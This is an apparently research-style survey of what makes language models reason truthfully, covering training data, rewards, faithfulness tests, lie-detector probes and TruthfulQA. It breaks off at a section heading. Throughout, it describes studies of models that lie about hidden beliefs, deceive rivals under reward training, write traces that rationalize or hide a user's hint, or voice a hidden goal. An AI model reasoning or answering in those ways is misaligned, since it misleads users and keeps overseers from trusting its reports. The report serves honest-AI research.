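# What Determines Whether Language Models Reason Truthfully: Training Data and Other Factors

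## What it means for a language model to reason truthfully

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) that it could write next. To produce an answer, the model selects a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Before answering a hard question, most recent models write out some working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, which may run to many pages. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides an exchange into the query, the trace and the answer.

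Reasoning in the ordinary sense means reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from one another, as John Pavlus describes it in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). A language model's reasoning trace often looks like this, but the model selects its tokens by the same procedure as for any other text, and the trace can contain false statements, bad inferences, or a tidy argument that had little to do with the answer. This report examines how much the composition of the training data determines which of these problems occur, and how much depends on the rewards used in training, the learning process, the model's capability and architecture, and the difficulty of the question.

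### Training stages

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, including web pages, books and code. The model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and training adjusts the network to reduce the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens), which raises the probability of the token that actually came next. This formula has no term for truth, so a sentence that puts a city in the wrong country counts as much as a correct one. The result, called a base model, can continue many kinds of text in many voices. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can write as a climate scientist or as a conspiracy theorist who calls climate change a hoax.

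All training after pretraining is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, one form of post-training, developers collect example responses, often with reasoning traces, and train the model to imitate them. The model is usually still scored on how well it predicts the next token, but on a much smaller, selected set of text.

In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces the responses itself. A scoring rule grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A preference reward depends on which responses people prefer, or which ones a second model predicts they would prefer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 reasoning model whose developers rewarded correct answers and proper formatting but did not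 score the content of the trace. Other developers use process supervision, which grades individual steps. The stages can also be combined. In STaR, a 2022 method, the model writes traces, the developers keep those that end in the right answer, and the model trains on them.

Writing out a reasoning trace can help a model reach an answer. One pass through the network performs a limited amount of computation, however hard the question is. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that written steps get around this limit because the model can record a partial result and condition later computation on it. But a trace that helps the model reach an answer may still not be a correct argument for that answer or an accurate account of where it came from.

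### Four properties that come apart

Truthful reasoning involves four separate properties:

- Accuracy: the statements in the trace are true of the world or of the problem.
- Validity: each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps.
- Honesty: the model states what it internally represents as true.
- Faithfulness: the trace reports what actually produced the answer.

Lee and Hockenmaier point out that some authors use "faithfulness" to mean consistency with the source text, which is closer to accuracy and validity. They also show how a single false sentence can fail in different ways. Suppose a trace includes the sentence "Albert Einstein died in 1965." This conflicts with the given facts if the query includes the true year, 1955, and it is a bad inference if earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76.

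A question with a simple answer, such as whether Rome or New York is farther north, makes the differences easier to see. Rome is farther north, at about 41.9 degrees compared with about 40.7 for New York. The table gives four cases that use only two different texts.

| Case | What the model writes | What lies behind it | Accurate | Valid | Honest | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | "Rome is at 41.9 degrees north and New York at 40.7. The higher latitude is farther north, so the answer is Rome." | The model represents both latitudes correctly, and comparing them produces the answer. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
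| (b) | "Rome is at 39.9 degrees north and New York at 40.7. The higher latitude is farther north, so the answer is New York." | The model has learned a wrong latitude for Rome, and comparing the two figures produces the answer. | no | yes | yes | yes |
| (c) | The same words as in (b) | The model represents Rome's latitude as 41.9, but the user has said that New York lies farther north, and the model goes along with the user. | no | yes | no | no |
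| (d) | The same words as in (a) | The user has suggested Rome. Had the user suggested New York, the model would have written a different trace and answered New York. | yes | yes | yes | no |

A reader with an atlas can tell (a) from (b), but can't tell (b) from (c), or (a) from (d), by reading more closely, because those pairs differ in what the model represents and in what it would have written under other circumstances. Every statement in (d) is true, but (d) is a rationalization, meaning that it justifies an answer the model reached on other grounds.

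Validity can also fail alone. "Rome is older than New York, so Rome lies farther north" joins two true statements with a worthless inference.

A model's trace and its answer can differ in honesty. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the AI Security Institute trained models to act on a hidden belief about the user's gender. In one example, the model honestly states in its trace that the user is female, then lies in its answer by denying that it has any information about the user's gender.

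### Truthful AI and honest AI

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, drew the distinction between truth and honesty that much later work relies on. They define three properties of an AI system, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

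A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. In case (b) the model is honest but deluded, so it states a falsehood. "Truthful" in this sense corresponds to accuracy and is narrower than truthful reasoning as a whole. Evans and colleagues describe a broader kind of truthfulness, which also rules out misleading people with true statements, but they consider it too vague to use as a standard.

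"Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) recommends that standards for AI target truthfulness first, because an inspector can check a statement against the world without a theory of what it means for a machine to believe something. Since nobody knows every truth, the paper proposes a standard against "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such.

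Their other reason concerns training. Suppose developers reward honesty, but the same training also happens to reward saying that New York is farther north than Rome. A model can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, which Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. This moves the model from case (c) to case (b) in the table, where it passes every honesty test but still gives the user the wrong city. Honesty therefore guarantees accuracy only if the model's beliefs are accurate.

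### Checking statements and steps

Accuracy is the easiest property to test. A person or program compares each statement in the trace with a reference, such as an atlas, or with the question if the statement restates part of it. True statements can still mislead through selection or framing, which Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call pragmatic distortion in *From Hallucination to Scheming*. They surveyed 50 benchmarks relevant to deceptive output and found that all tested for fabricated content, three touched on pragmatic distortion, and none focused mainly on it.

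A failed fact check also doesn't identify the cause of the error. Shi and colleagues imagine a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and fill the gap with something plausible. It may have the information but agree with the user anyway, because training rewarded agreement. Or it may be pursuing an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. Better training text might fix the first problem but do little for the other two, so a count of false statements is weak evidence about the role of training data unless other evidence narrows down the cause.

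Researchers can use a program to check the validity of reasoning steps when a problem has a formal structure. Puduppully and colleagues use synthetic word problems whose generator records which quantities depend on which others. Their program checks that the trace defines every name before using it, uses the right inputs in each definition, does the arithmetic correctly, and ends at the quantity to be found. In one example, two quantities both equal 21, and a step that uses the wrong one fails the check even though its sum is correct. The program doesn't check which operation combines two quantities, so a trace with a wrong answer can still pass.

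Checks that look only at the arithmetic miss far more. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, tested the equations in traces from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small, old model, on grade-school mathematics. In 67.1% of the wrong first attempts, every equation was true. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, then 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. Each equation is true, but the right answer is $18. The percentage will differ for stronger models, but the weakness is general, because an equation check tests whether the model did its sums correctly and gives little evidence of whether they were the right sums. There is usually no program to check reasoning in ordinary prose, so graders rely on a scoring guide and their own judgement, which Nwadike and colleagues treat as weaker evidence.

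### Reading what a model represents as true

Measuring a model's honesty requires an estimate of its beliefs, and one way to get this is to question the model under neutral conditions. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave models a prompt that pressured them to make a false statement, and separately asked them about the same matter three times without pressure. A consistent neutral answer counts as the belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts it counts as a lie. "Accuracy" in their work means whether the beliefs are true, which corresponds to what Evans and colleagues call being undeluded. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty tended to fall (−0.60), which is good evidence that the two differ in practice. The method assumes that the neutral answer is sincere.

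The other way is to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recorded the activations of LLaMA-2 models on simple statements, such as ones that place a city in a country. Their simplest probe subtracts the average activation over false statements, μ⁻, from the average over true ones, μ⁺, to get θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. It scores a new activation *x* by how far *x* points along θ. In the larger models, probes fitted on one topic also worked on others, and altering the activations could make a model treat false statements as true.

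Such a probe might detect probable text rather than true text, so Marks and Tegmark included negated sentences. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false.

Probes may still be detecting something other than truth, because a probe learns whatever separates its training examples, and truth is usually correlated with other properties. Von Klinski and colleagues built three tests in which truth conflicts with the likelihood of the text, the beliefs of a character the model is playing, or compliance with an instruction. In the instruction test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, and the probe has to rate "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]". All eight earlier probes they examined failed at least one of the three tests.

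*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to separate the true answer from the expected one. The model should tell a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies the two answers are identical, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be tracking either one. Jayabahu used rewards to train a Gemma-2-9B model until it deceived rivals every time. On the rival conversations, the ally-only probe scored 0.006, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It ranked nearly everything backwards, and a researcher might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth. But a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The prompt states the secret bit, so this second probe may be detecting a copy of the input rather than anything like a belief.

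Cooney and colleagues compared models that lie because a prompt tells them to with models that lie because of fine-tuning. For detectors that use activations or token probabilities, median balanced accuracy was 0.81 to 0.85 on the prompted models and 0.50 to 0.65 on the fine-tuned ones (chance is 0.50). They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. They also describe a circular problem that better engineering may not remove. Testing a lie detector requires a model whose beliefs researchers already know, and establishing those beliefs is itself a form of lie detection.

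### Two senses of faithfulness

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision. A faithful explanation may leave out minor computations. Researchers test for faithfulness by changing something and observing the effect on the answer.

Researchers can test whether a trace is faithful by changing the prompt. In the Rome example, a researcher asks the question once without a hint, once with a hint suggesting Rome and once with a hint suggesting New York. If the answer follows the hint and the trace never mentions it, the trace is unfaithful, and models often behave this way. Barez and colleagues note that even if a model acknowledges every planted hint, it may still leave out other causes of its answer.

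Researchers can also change the trace, for example by replacing 41.9 with 39.9, and let the model continue from there. If the answer remains Rome, the written latitude probably had little effect on it. But the model might never have produced the edited text itself, and Barez and colleagues warn that its behaviour may change for that reason alone. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* raises another objection with a thought experiment. Someone takes control of a person's voice, makes it say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and returns control just before the person names the language spoken in Paris. A person who says "French" is right but fails the test, because the answer doesn't follow from the inserted claim.

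The same essay distinguishes two senses of "faithfulness" that are often confused, though neither implies the other. A trace is faithful in the first sense if the model produces the trace from the question and the answer from the trace alone. It is faithful in the second sense if it describes the process that produced the answer.

In case (d), the user's hint can shape the trace, which then determines the answer. The trace passes the editing test, because editing the latitudes would change the city, but it doesn't describe the hint that decided the answer. The essay also raises a more unusual possibility, in which the trace's wording carries a hidden message that affects the answer in a way no reader can see.

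A reasoning trace is most likely to describe the model's computation accurately without affecting its answer when the question is easy. For example, a model may compare two cities' latitudes internally and choose Rome before it writes anything, then write that comparison down. Editing the trace would not change the answer, even though the original text was a correct account. A low score on an editing test is therefore weaker evidence that the trace is inaccurate when the model could have answered without one.

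## The claim that training data decides, and how it could be tested

The data view is the claim that the composition of the training data mainly decides whether a language model reasons truthfully. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Pretraining makes a model reproduce the patterns in its text.
2. That text contains both truthful and untruthful human reasoning.
3. Post-training mostly selects among patterns that the model has already learned.
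4. So the mix of data decides how truthfully the model reasons.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the claims about pretraining and post-training in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They argue that a model learns during pretraining to simulate the many people and characters in its text, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. In one example, they wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's trace, with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". This is a stock goal in stories about dangerous AI, and they find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this answer. The model probably took the goal from its pretraining text.

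The data view has a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, the reward, the learning process and the model's size make little difference to how truthfully a model reasons once developers have fixed the training text. On the weak version, data sets the range of reasoning that a model can come to produce, and other factors determine where in that range it ends up. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that pretraining sets a ceiling, because no amount of post-training can draw out a capability that the model never acquired. This claim is about ability, and it fits the weak version as well as the strong one, since a model with a fixed ceiling may still have both candid and misleading ways to reason.

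If the strong version is right, two models trained on the same text should be about equally truthful, even if their developers reward different things. If only the weak version is right, rewards can change a model's truthfulness, but only towards kinds of reasoning it already sometimes produces.

### What a model can copy from human text

Some false reasoning doesn't resemble anything people write, which is a problem for the premise that models reproduce the patterns in their training text. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in its reasoning trace, called it incorrect in its answer, then apologised a line later and called it correct. They suspect that the model has conflicting expectations about how the Assistant behaves and fails to combine them. They attribute other odd mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word, to limited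 capability. If they are right, these errors are compatible with their account, but training on a better mix of honest and dishonest text would do little to remove them.

A passage can change from true to false when a model copies it, which complicates the premise that training text contains truthful and untruthful reasoning. The sentence "I ran this on my laptop and it printed 12" may be true when a programmer writes it, but it is false when a model does, because the model has no laptop. Marks and colleagues cite a report that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, sometimes described running code on its own MacBook Pro, and they found Claude writing about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar.

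This matters most for faithfulness. A person's candid account of solving a problem describes how that person reached the answer, and a model can imitate the account perfectly after reaching the answer in some other way. Removing every lie from the pretraining text would therefore not make reasoning traces faithful. Accuracy and validity carry over more easily from the training text, because a correct latitude or a sound inference remains correct whoever writes it.

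### Selecting patterns or building new ones

Researchers who know which ways of reasoning a model has already seen can test whether post-training only selects among them. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic problems in which arbitrary symbols stand for numbers, so that it could not rely on familiar sums. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on solutions that work forward from the start, another on solutions that work backward from the end, and a third on a random mixture.

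All three copies solved about 80% of short problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then trained them on longer ones, using reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The copy that had seen both methods learned to match the method to the problem and reached at least 95%. The forward-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%, and neither discovered the method missing from its examples. This is good evidence for selection, at least over a few hundred training steps on a small model.

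Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, also found that reinforcement learning amplifies one existing pattern, but the pretraining mix did not reliably predict which one. They trained models from scratch on mathematical text and sets of worked solutions with recognisable formats. Before reinforcement learning, one model with 150 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) wrote 62% of its solutions in the format of a set called OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in the format of another, TinyGSM. Reinforcement learning made it switch almost entirely to TinyGSM. A model pretrained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 started with similar shares but switched to OpenMathInstruct1 instead, even though its TinyGSM solutions had been more accurate.

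Model size also mattered. After training on the same mixture, a model with a billion parameters came to favour solutions in ordinary prose, while one with 150 million came to favour short programs. This counts against the strong version of the data view, because the models came to reason differently even though the text and the reward were the same. The difference was in format, though, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure honesty or faithfulness.

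In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide the best evidence that post-training can do more than select. They trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters according to fixed rules, one rule at a time. They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct single letter within a limited trace length. The model could solve the hardest problems within that limit only by combining several rules into one step. For instance, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", a valid shortcut turns "bae" directly into "a".

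Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards it solved such problems within 16 attempts, using valid shortcuts that its pretraining text had never shown as single steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B, a larger pretrained model, to simplify logical circuits. It learned to simplify "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, which nobody had demonstrated and training had never required. It applied this shortcut correctly in seven of nine test cases.

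This refutes the idea that reinforcement learning only makes whole traces from the starting model more common. The weak version of the data view could still be true, because the model had learned the individual rules beforehand. But the result makes it much harder to tell from the training text what range of behavior the data allows. If a model can assemble familiar steps into a new valid procedure, it could presumably also assemble familiar phrases into a new kind of misleading argument, and counting the lies in its pretraining text would not predict that.

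### Why data and reward overlap

In reinforcement learning, the training text is the model's own output. Suppose a correct response *y* to a question *x* gets a reward *r* of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The basic update to the network is the average of *r*(*x*,*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*|*x*), where ∇log *p*(*y*|*x*) is the direction that makes *y* more probable. Wrong responses contribute nothing, so this is the update for imitating the correct ones.

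A developer who keeps only the reasoning traces that end in the right answer changes the training data and also applies an outcome reward. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) treats fine-tuning on a model's own correct outputs as an approximation to reinforcement learning. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes removing bad examples from a fine-tuning set as a form of reward-weighted training, and gives STaR as an example.

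The two methods can still have different effects. Abdulsalam and colleagues used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same question. It makes a feature more likely if it is more frequent among the successes than among the failures, and less likely if the reverse is true. If an invalid step appears in two of four correct traces and in all four wrong ones, filtering discards the wrong traces and leaves two examples of the invalid step for the model to imitate, whereas GRPO makes the step less likely. In the string-rewriting experiment, fine-tuning on filtered traces led to many more invalid steps than GRPO did with the same questions and the same reward for final answers, so the learning process affected the validity of the reasoning.

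Rewards used to train one model can also affect the training data of the next. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes how companies keep traces from successful reinforcement learning and mix them into the training text of later models. A habit that a reward encouraged in one model, such as leaving out the user's hint, could then appear in its successor's pretraining text as an ordinary pattern.

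If "data" includes the text that models write during training, the strong version of the data view is almost true by definition, because every effect of a reward comes through such text. The claim can be tested only if "data" means the examples that exist before the model under study starts to generate and score its own.

### How a reward changes the starting mix

Even if post-training only selected among patterns the model already had, the training data alone would not determine how the model reasons, because the mix of patterns afterwards depends on the reward as well as on the mix beforehand. A standard result shows how the two combine.

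Let *x* be a question and *y* a complete response, including its trace. The starting model writes *y* with probability *p*₀(*y*|*x*), and the new model writes it with probability *p*(*y*|*x*). The starting model is usually one that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, so *p*₀ reflects both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning examples. The reward is *r*(*x*,*y*). Developers often look for the *p* that maximizes

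average reward − *b* × Σ *p*(*y*|*x*) log[*p*(*y*|*x*)/*p*₀(*y*|*x*)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses. This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the new one moves away. The positive number *b* sets the price of moving. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty the best solution is a model that writes only the highest-scoring response.

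The solution is

*p*\*(*y*|*x*) = *p*₀(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/*b*) / *Z*(*x*),

where *p*\* is the best possible *p*, and *Z*(*x*) is the sum of *p*₀(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/*b*) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since *Z*(*x*) is the same for every response to a question, *p*\* is proportional to *p*₀ exp(*r*/*b*).

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives a short derivation. Adding a little probability to a response *y* changes the objective at the rate

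*r*(*x*,*y*) − *b* log[*p*(*y*|*x*)/*p*₀(*y*|*x*)] − *b*.

At the best solution, this rate must be the same for every response. Otherwise, shifting probability from a response with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the total. So log[*p*(*y*|*x*)/*p*₀(*y*|*x*)] equals *r*(*x*,*y*)/*b* plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

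Now suppose that a user has hinted at an answer. Some of the model's traces are candid and mention the hint. Others are rationalizations, which omit the hint and present a tidy argument. Raters like tidy arguments, so every rationalizing trace gets a reward 1 higher than every candid one. Under the formula, training then multiplies the odds of a rationalizing trace by exp(1/*b*). If 20% of traces are rationalizations before training, the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. At *b* = 0.5, training multiplies those odds by about 7.39, to about 1.85, which is a share of 65%.

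| Starting share of rationalizing traces | Extra reward | *b* | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.5 | about 65% |
| 20% | 1 | 0.25 | about 93% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.25 | about 5% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.1 | about 96% |
| 20% | 0 | any | 20% |

With *b* = 0.25, the model ends at 5% or 93% depending on its starting mix, so the data matters a great deal. But a model that starts at 20% can end at 20%, 65% or 93% depending on the reward and the penalty, which contradicts the strong version. The strong version holds only when the rewards are equal. An outcome reward makes them equal if candid and rationalizing traces reach the right answer equally often, and training then leaves the mix the model learned from its text unchanged.

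The row that ends at 96% is also a problem for the weak version. A low starting share makes a pattern harder to amplify, but the formula sets no firm limit unless the share is exactly zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models usually give every token some probability, so almost no response is impossible, although many are extremely unlikely. If data does set a range, the limits must come from something the formula leaves out.

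### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the best possible solution, as if training could weigh every response the model might write. In practice, training can reward only the responses the model does write. If 0.1% of traces are of a certain kind, a batch of 64 has about a 6% chance of containing at least one.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning then didn't improve two of the models. The third, Gemma-3-1B, improved from zero to 48%. Its training records showed that it had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems, which was enough for learning to begin.

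A few examples changed the outcome for the other two. After Qu fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 100 worked combinations, the model solved about 6% of the test problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45%. With 300 examples, reinforcement learning raised the score from 75% to 99%. Qu concludes that the dispute over whether reinforcement learning amplifies old abilities or creates new ones has no general answer, because the result depends on whether the starting model ever produces a complete solution. The tasks are artificial, but the same reasoning should apply to candour. If a model almost never admits that a hint influenced its answer, rewarding such admissions will have little effect until someone adds examples of them to its training.

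Training also stops before it reaches the best solution, so the same starting mix can produce different models depending on how long developers train. The size of the penalty may matter less than the formula implies. When Zhao and colleagues increased it tenfold in one experiment, the model kept some solutions in a less favoured format but reached similar accuracy. Removing the penalty also gave similar performance, although under the formula the model should then produce only its best-scoring responses.

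Finally, the formula treats each question separately, while a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which fine-tuning on insecure code led models to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. When researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the effect disappeared, although the code was the same. What a model learns from bad examples therefore depends on their context as well as their share of the data set.

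### Experiments that separate the causes

Researchers can test what data contributes by training models from scratch on text they control, changing one feature of that text and keeping all later training the same. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied how often simple problems in a new setting appeared during pretraining. They found that reinforcement learning could build on these problems when they made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0.1%.

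Abdulsalam and colleagues used this design to separate the effect of how much of one kind of example the data contains from the effect of how those examples are arranged. They made two pretraining sets for a string-rewriting task, both with the same proportion of steps that shorten a string. These steps tended to follow one another in one set and were more scattered in the other. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer valid shortcuts after pretraining on the scattered set. So even a strict version of the claim that "the mix of data decides" has to cover how the text is organised as well as the share of each kind. Training from scratch gives the clearest evidence about cause, but cost usually restricts it to small models and artificial tasks, and Zhao and colleagues' results show that an effect can change with model size.

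A design that takes less compute swaps fine-tuning sets between existing models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained all four combinations of two pretrained models and two fine-tuning sets. If a behaviour comes from the fine-tuning data, models that share a fine-tuning set should behave alike, and if it comes from pretraining, models built from the same pretrained model should. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, to measure chance variation. The human-like biases they measured followed the pretrained model more closely than the fine-tuning set. But their main pair, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining text, so the swap alone cannot show that the text was responsible.

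Researchers can also hold the initial data fixed and change the reward. Zhang and colleagues started from the same model and the same questions, and rewarded either the final answer alone, a weighted combination of the answer and the individual steps, or the answer only if every step was correct. Rewarding the steps reduced errors in the reasoning. The data stays fixed only at the start, because models trained with different rewards write different responses and then learn from them. The comparison therefore measures the whole effect of the reward, including its effect on the text the model generates and learns from.

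A direct test of the data view would vary both the pretraining data and the reward. For example, researchers could pretrain models on text with different shares of rationalizing traces, then train each model with several rewards. If the strong version of the view is right, only the pretraining share should matter much. The formula instead predicts that a given reward will multiply the odds of rationalization by the same factor whatever the starting share, unless that share is so low that the model never writes such a trace during training.

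Comparing two released models can't replace these experiments. Many studies of reinforcement learning use the Qwen models, but Zhao and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in their pretraining data. Models from different companies also tend to differ in size, architecture, rewards and length of training. Each model is usually the result of a single training run, so it is hard to rule out chance as the cause of a difference between two models.

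The worked example shows that more careful testing of the finished models would not solve this, because different training histories can produce the same behaviour. A model that rationalizes in 65% of its traces may have started at 20% and received a moderate push from its reward (*b* = 0.5), or started at about 3% and received a stronger one (*b* = 0.25). It may also have learned the habit entirely from its training text, starting at 65%, with a reward that made no difference.

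## True and false statements in pretraining text

Web text contains conflicting answers to many questions, and the pretraining objective doesn't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. If a model only reproduced the proportions in its text, it would usually give the most common answer. To test whether training data determines truthfulness, researchers therefore need to find out whether models learn the most common answers or the true ones, and whether training on text with fewer false statements would make them more accurate.

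### Imitative falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood on the model's training distribution. Other errors come from learning that distribution badly. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14,812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. Larger models should be better at multiplication but also at reproducing popular mistakes, so Lin and colleagues expected them to be less truthful on questions that invite a misconception.

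"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tests models on 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The largest GPT-3 did best of the models tested, giving true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. In another family, GPT-Neo/J, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

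Two features of the test made this pattern more likely. Answers such as "No comment" count as true, which helps small models that say little. Lin and colleagues also discarded candidate questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, so its low score partly reflects how they chose the questions. But GPT-Neo/J, which they didn't use to choose questions, showed the same trend. When Lin and colleagues changed a few words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, but rewording the original questions made little difference. The misconceptions therefore explain the pattern better than the phrasing does.

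The trend has since reversed. *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 follow-up by the benchmark's creators, reports that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level at choosing between one true and one false answer. Recent base models also seem to improve with size, which the 2021 explanation does not easily account for, because base models are still trained only to predict text. However, they score well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training makes models considerably more truthful.

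High scores on the multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA should be treated with some caution. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original version without access to the questions. The two-answer version has a similar weakness. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a classifier that uses only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and whether it opens with a negation, picks the true answer 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. It can do this because 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

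### Problems with a right and a wrong solution

Nobody knows how often GPT-3's training text repeated each misconception, so TruthfulQA cannot isolate the effect of frequency. Krestnikov (2026) controlled frequency in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus and coherent in another, meaning that one false rule produced the wrong solution to every problem of a given type. Such a rule could, for example, always give the derivative of *x*ⁿ as *nx*ⁿ.

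The usual test compares the correct solution with a single wrong one and counts how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. This exaggerates the model's preference for correct solutions when the errors are random. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but cannot predict which of ten equally likely errors will appear. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error 5%. The correct solution is then ten times as probable as any single error and wins every comparison, although the model has only matched the proportions in its training text.

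Krestnikov instead measured

share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(wrongᵢ)],

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for the problem. The model in the example scores 0.5/(0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or exactly 50%, however many errors are possible. The table compares the measures on the main corpora.

| Parameters | Share against all possible random errors | Share against only the random error in the corpus | Pairwise comparisons won, random errors | Share against a coherent false rule |
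|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution has a share of 59.0%, nine points above the baseline. In the pairwise test, it is 37 points above the baseline. On a second corpus with a different generator, the share was 59.4% at the same model size.

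Small models also give probability to solutions that never appeared in training, so the smaller models' low shares don't show that they favored errors. On a related set of problems with no errors in the training text, the correct answer's share was 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter model and 64.1% for the smallest.

The correct solution had no advantage over solutions that followed coherent false rules at any size. The model favoured the correct solution in slightly under 50% of pairs because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to be more probable. Among problems with solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. When the false rule was more common than the correct one, the model favoured it. It preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Comparing solutions in pairs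 is fair here because each problem has only one possible wrong solution.

Krestnikov also found no such filtering when Wikipedia paragraphs were altered consistently, for example by replacing every "France" with "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favoured the original in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs.

### Predictable errors

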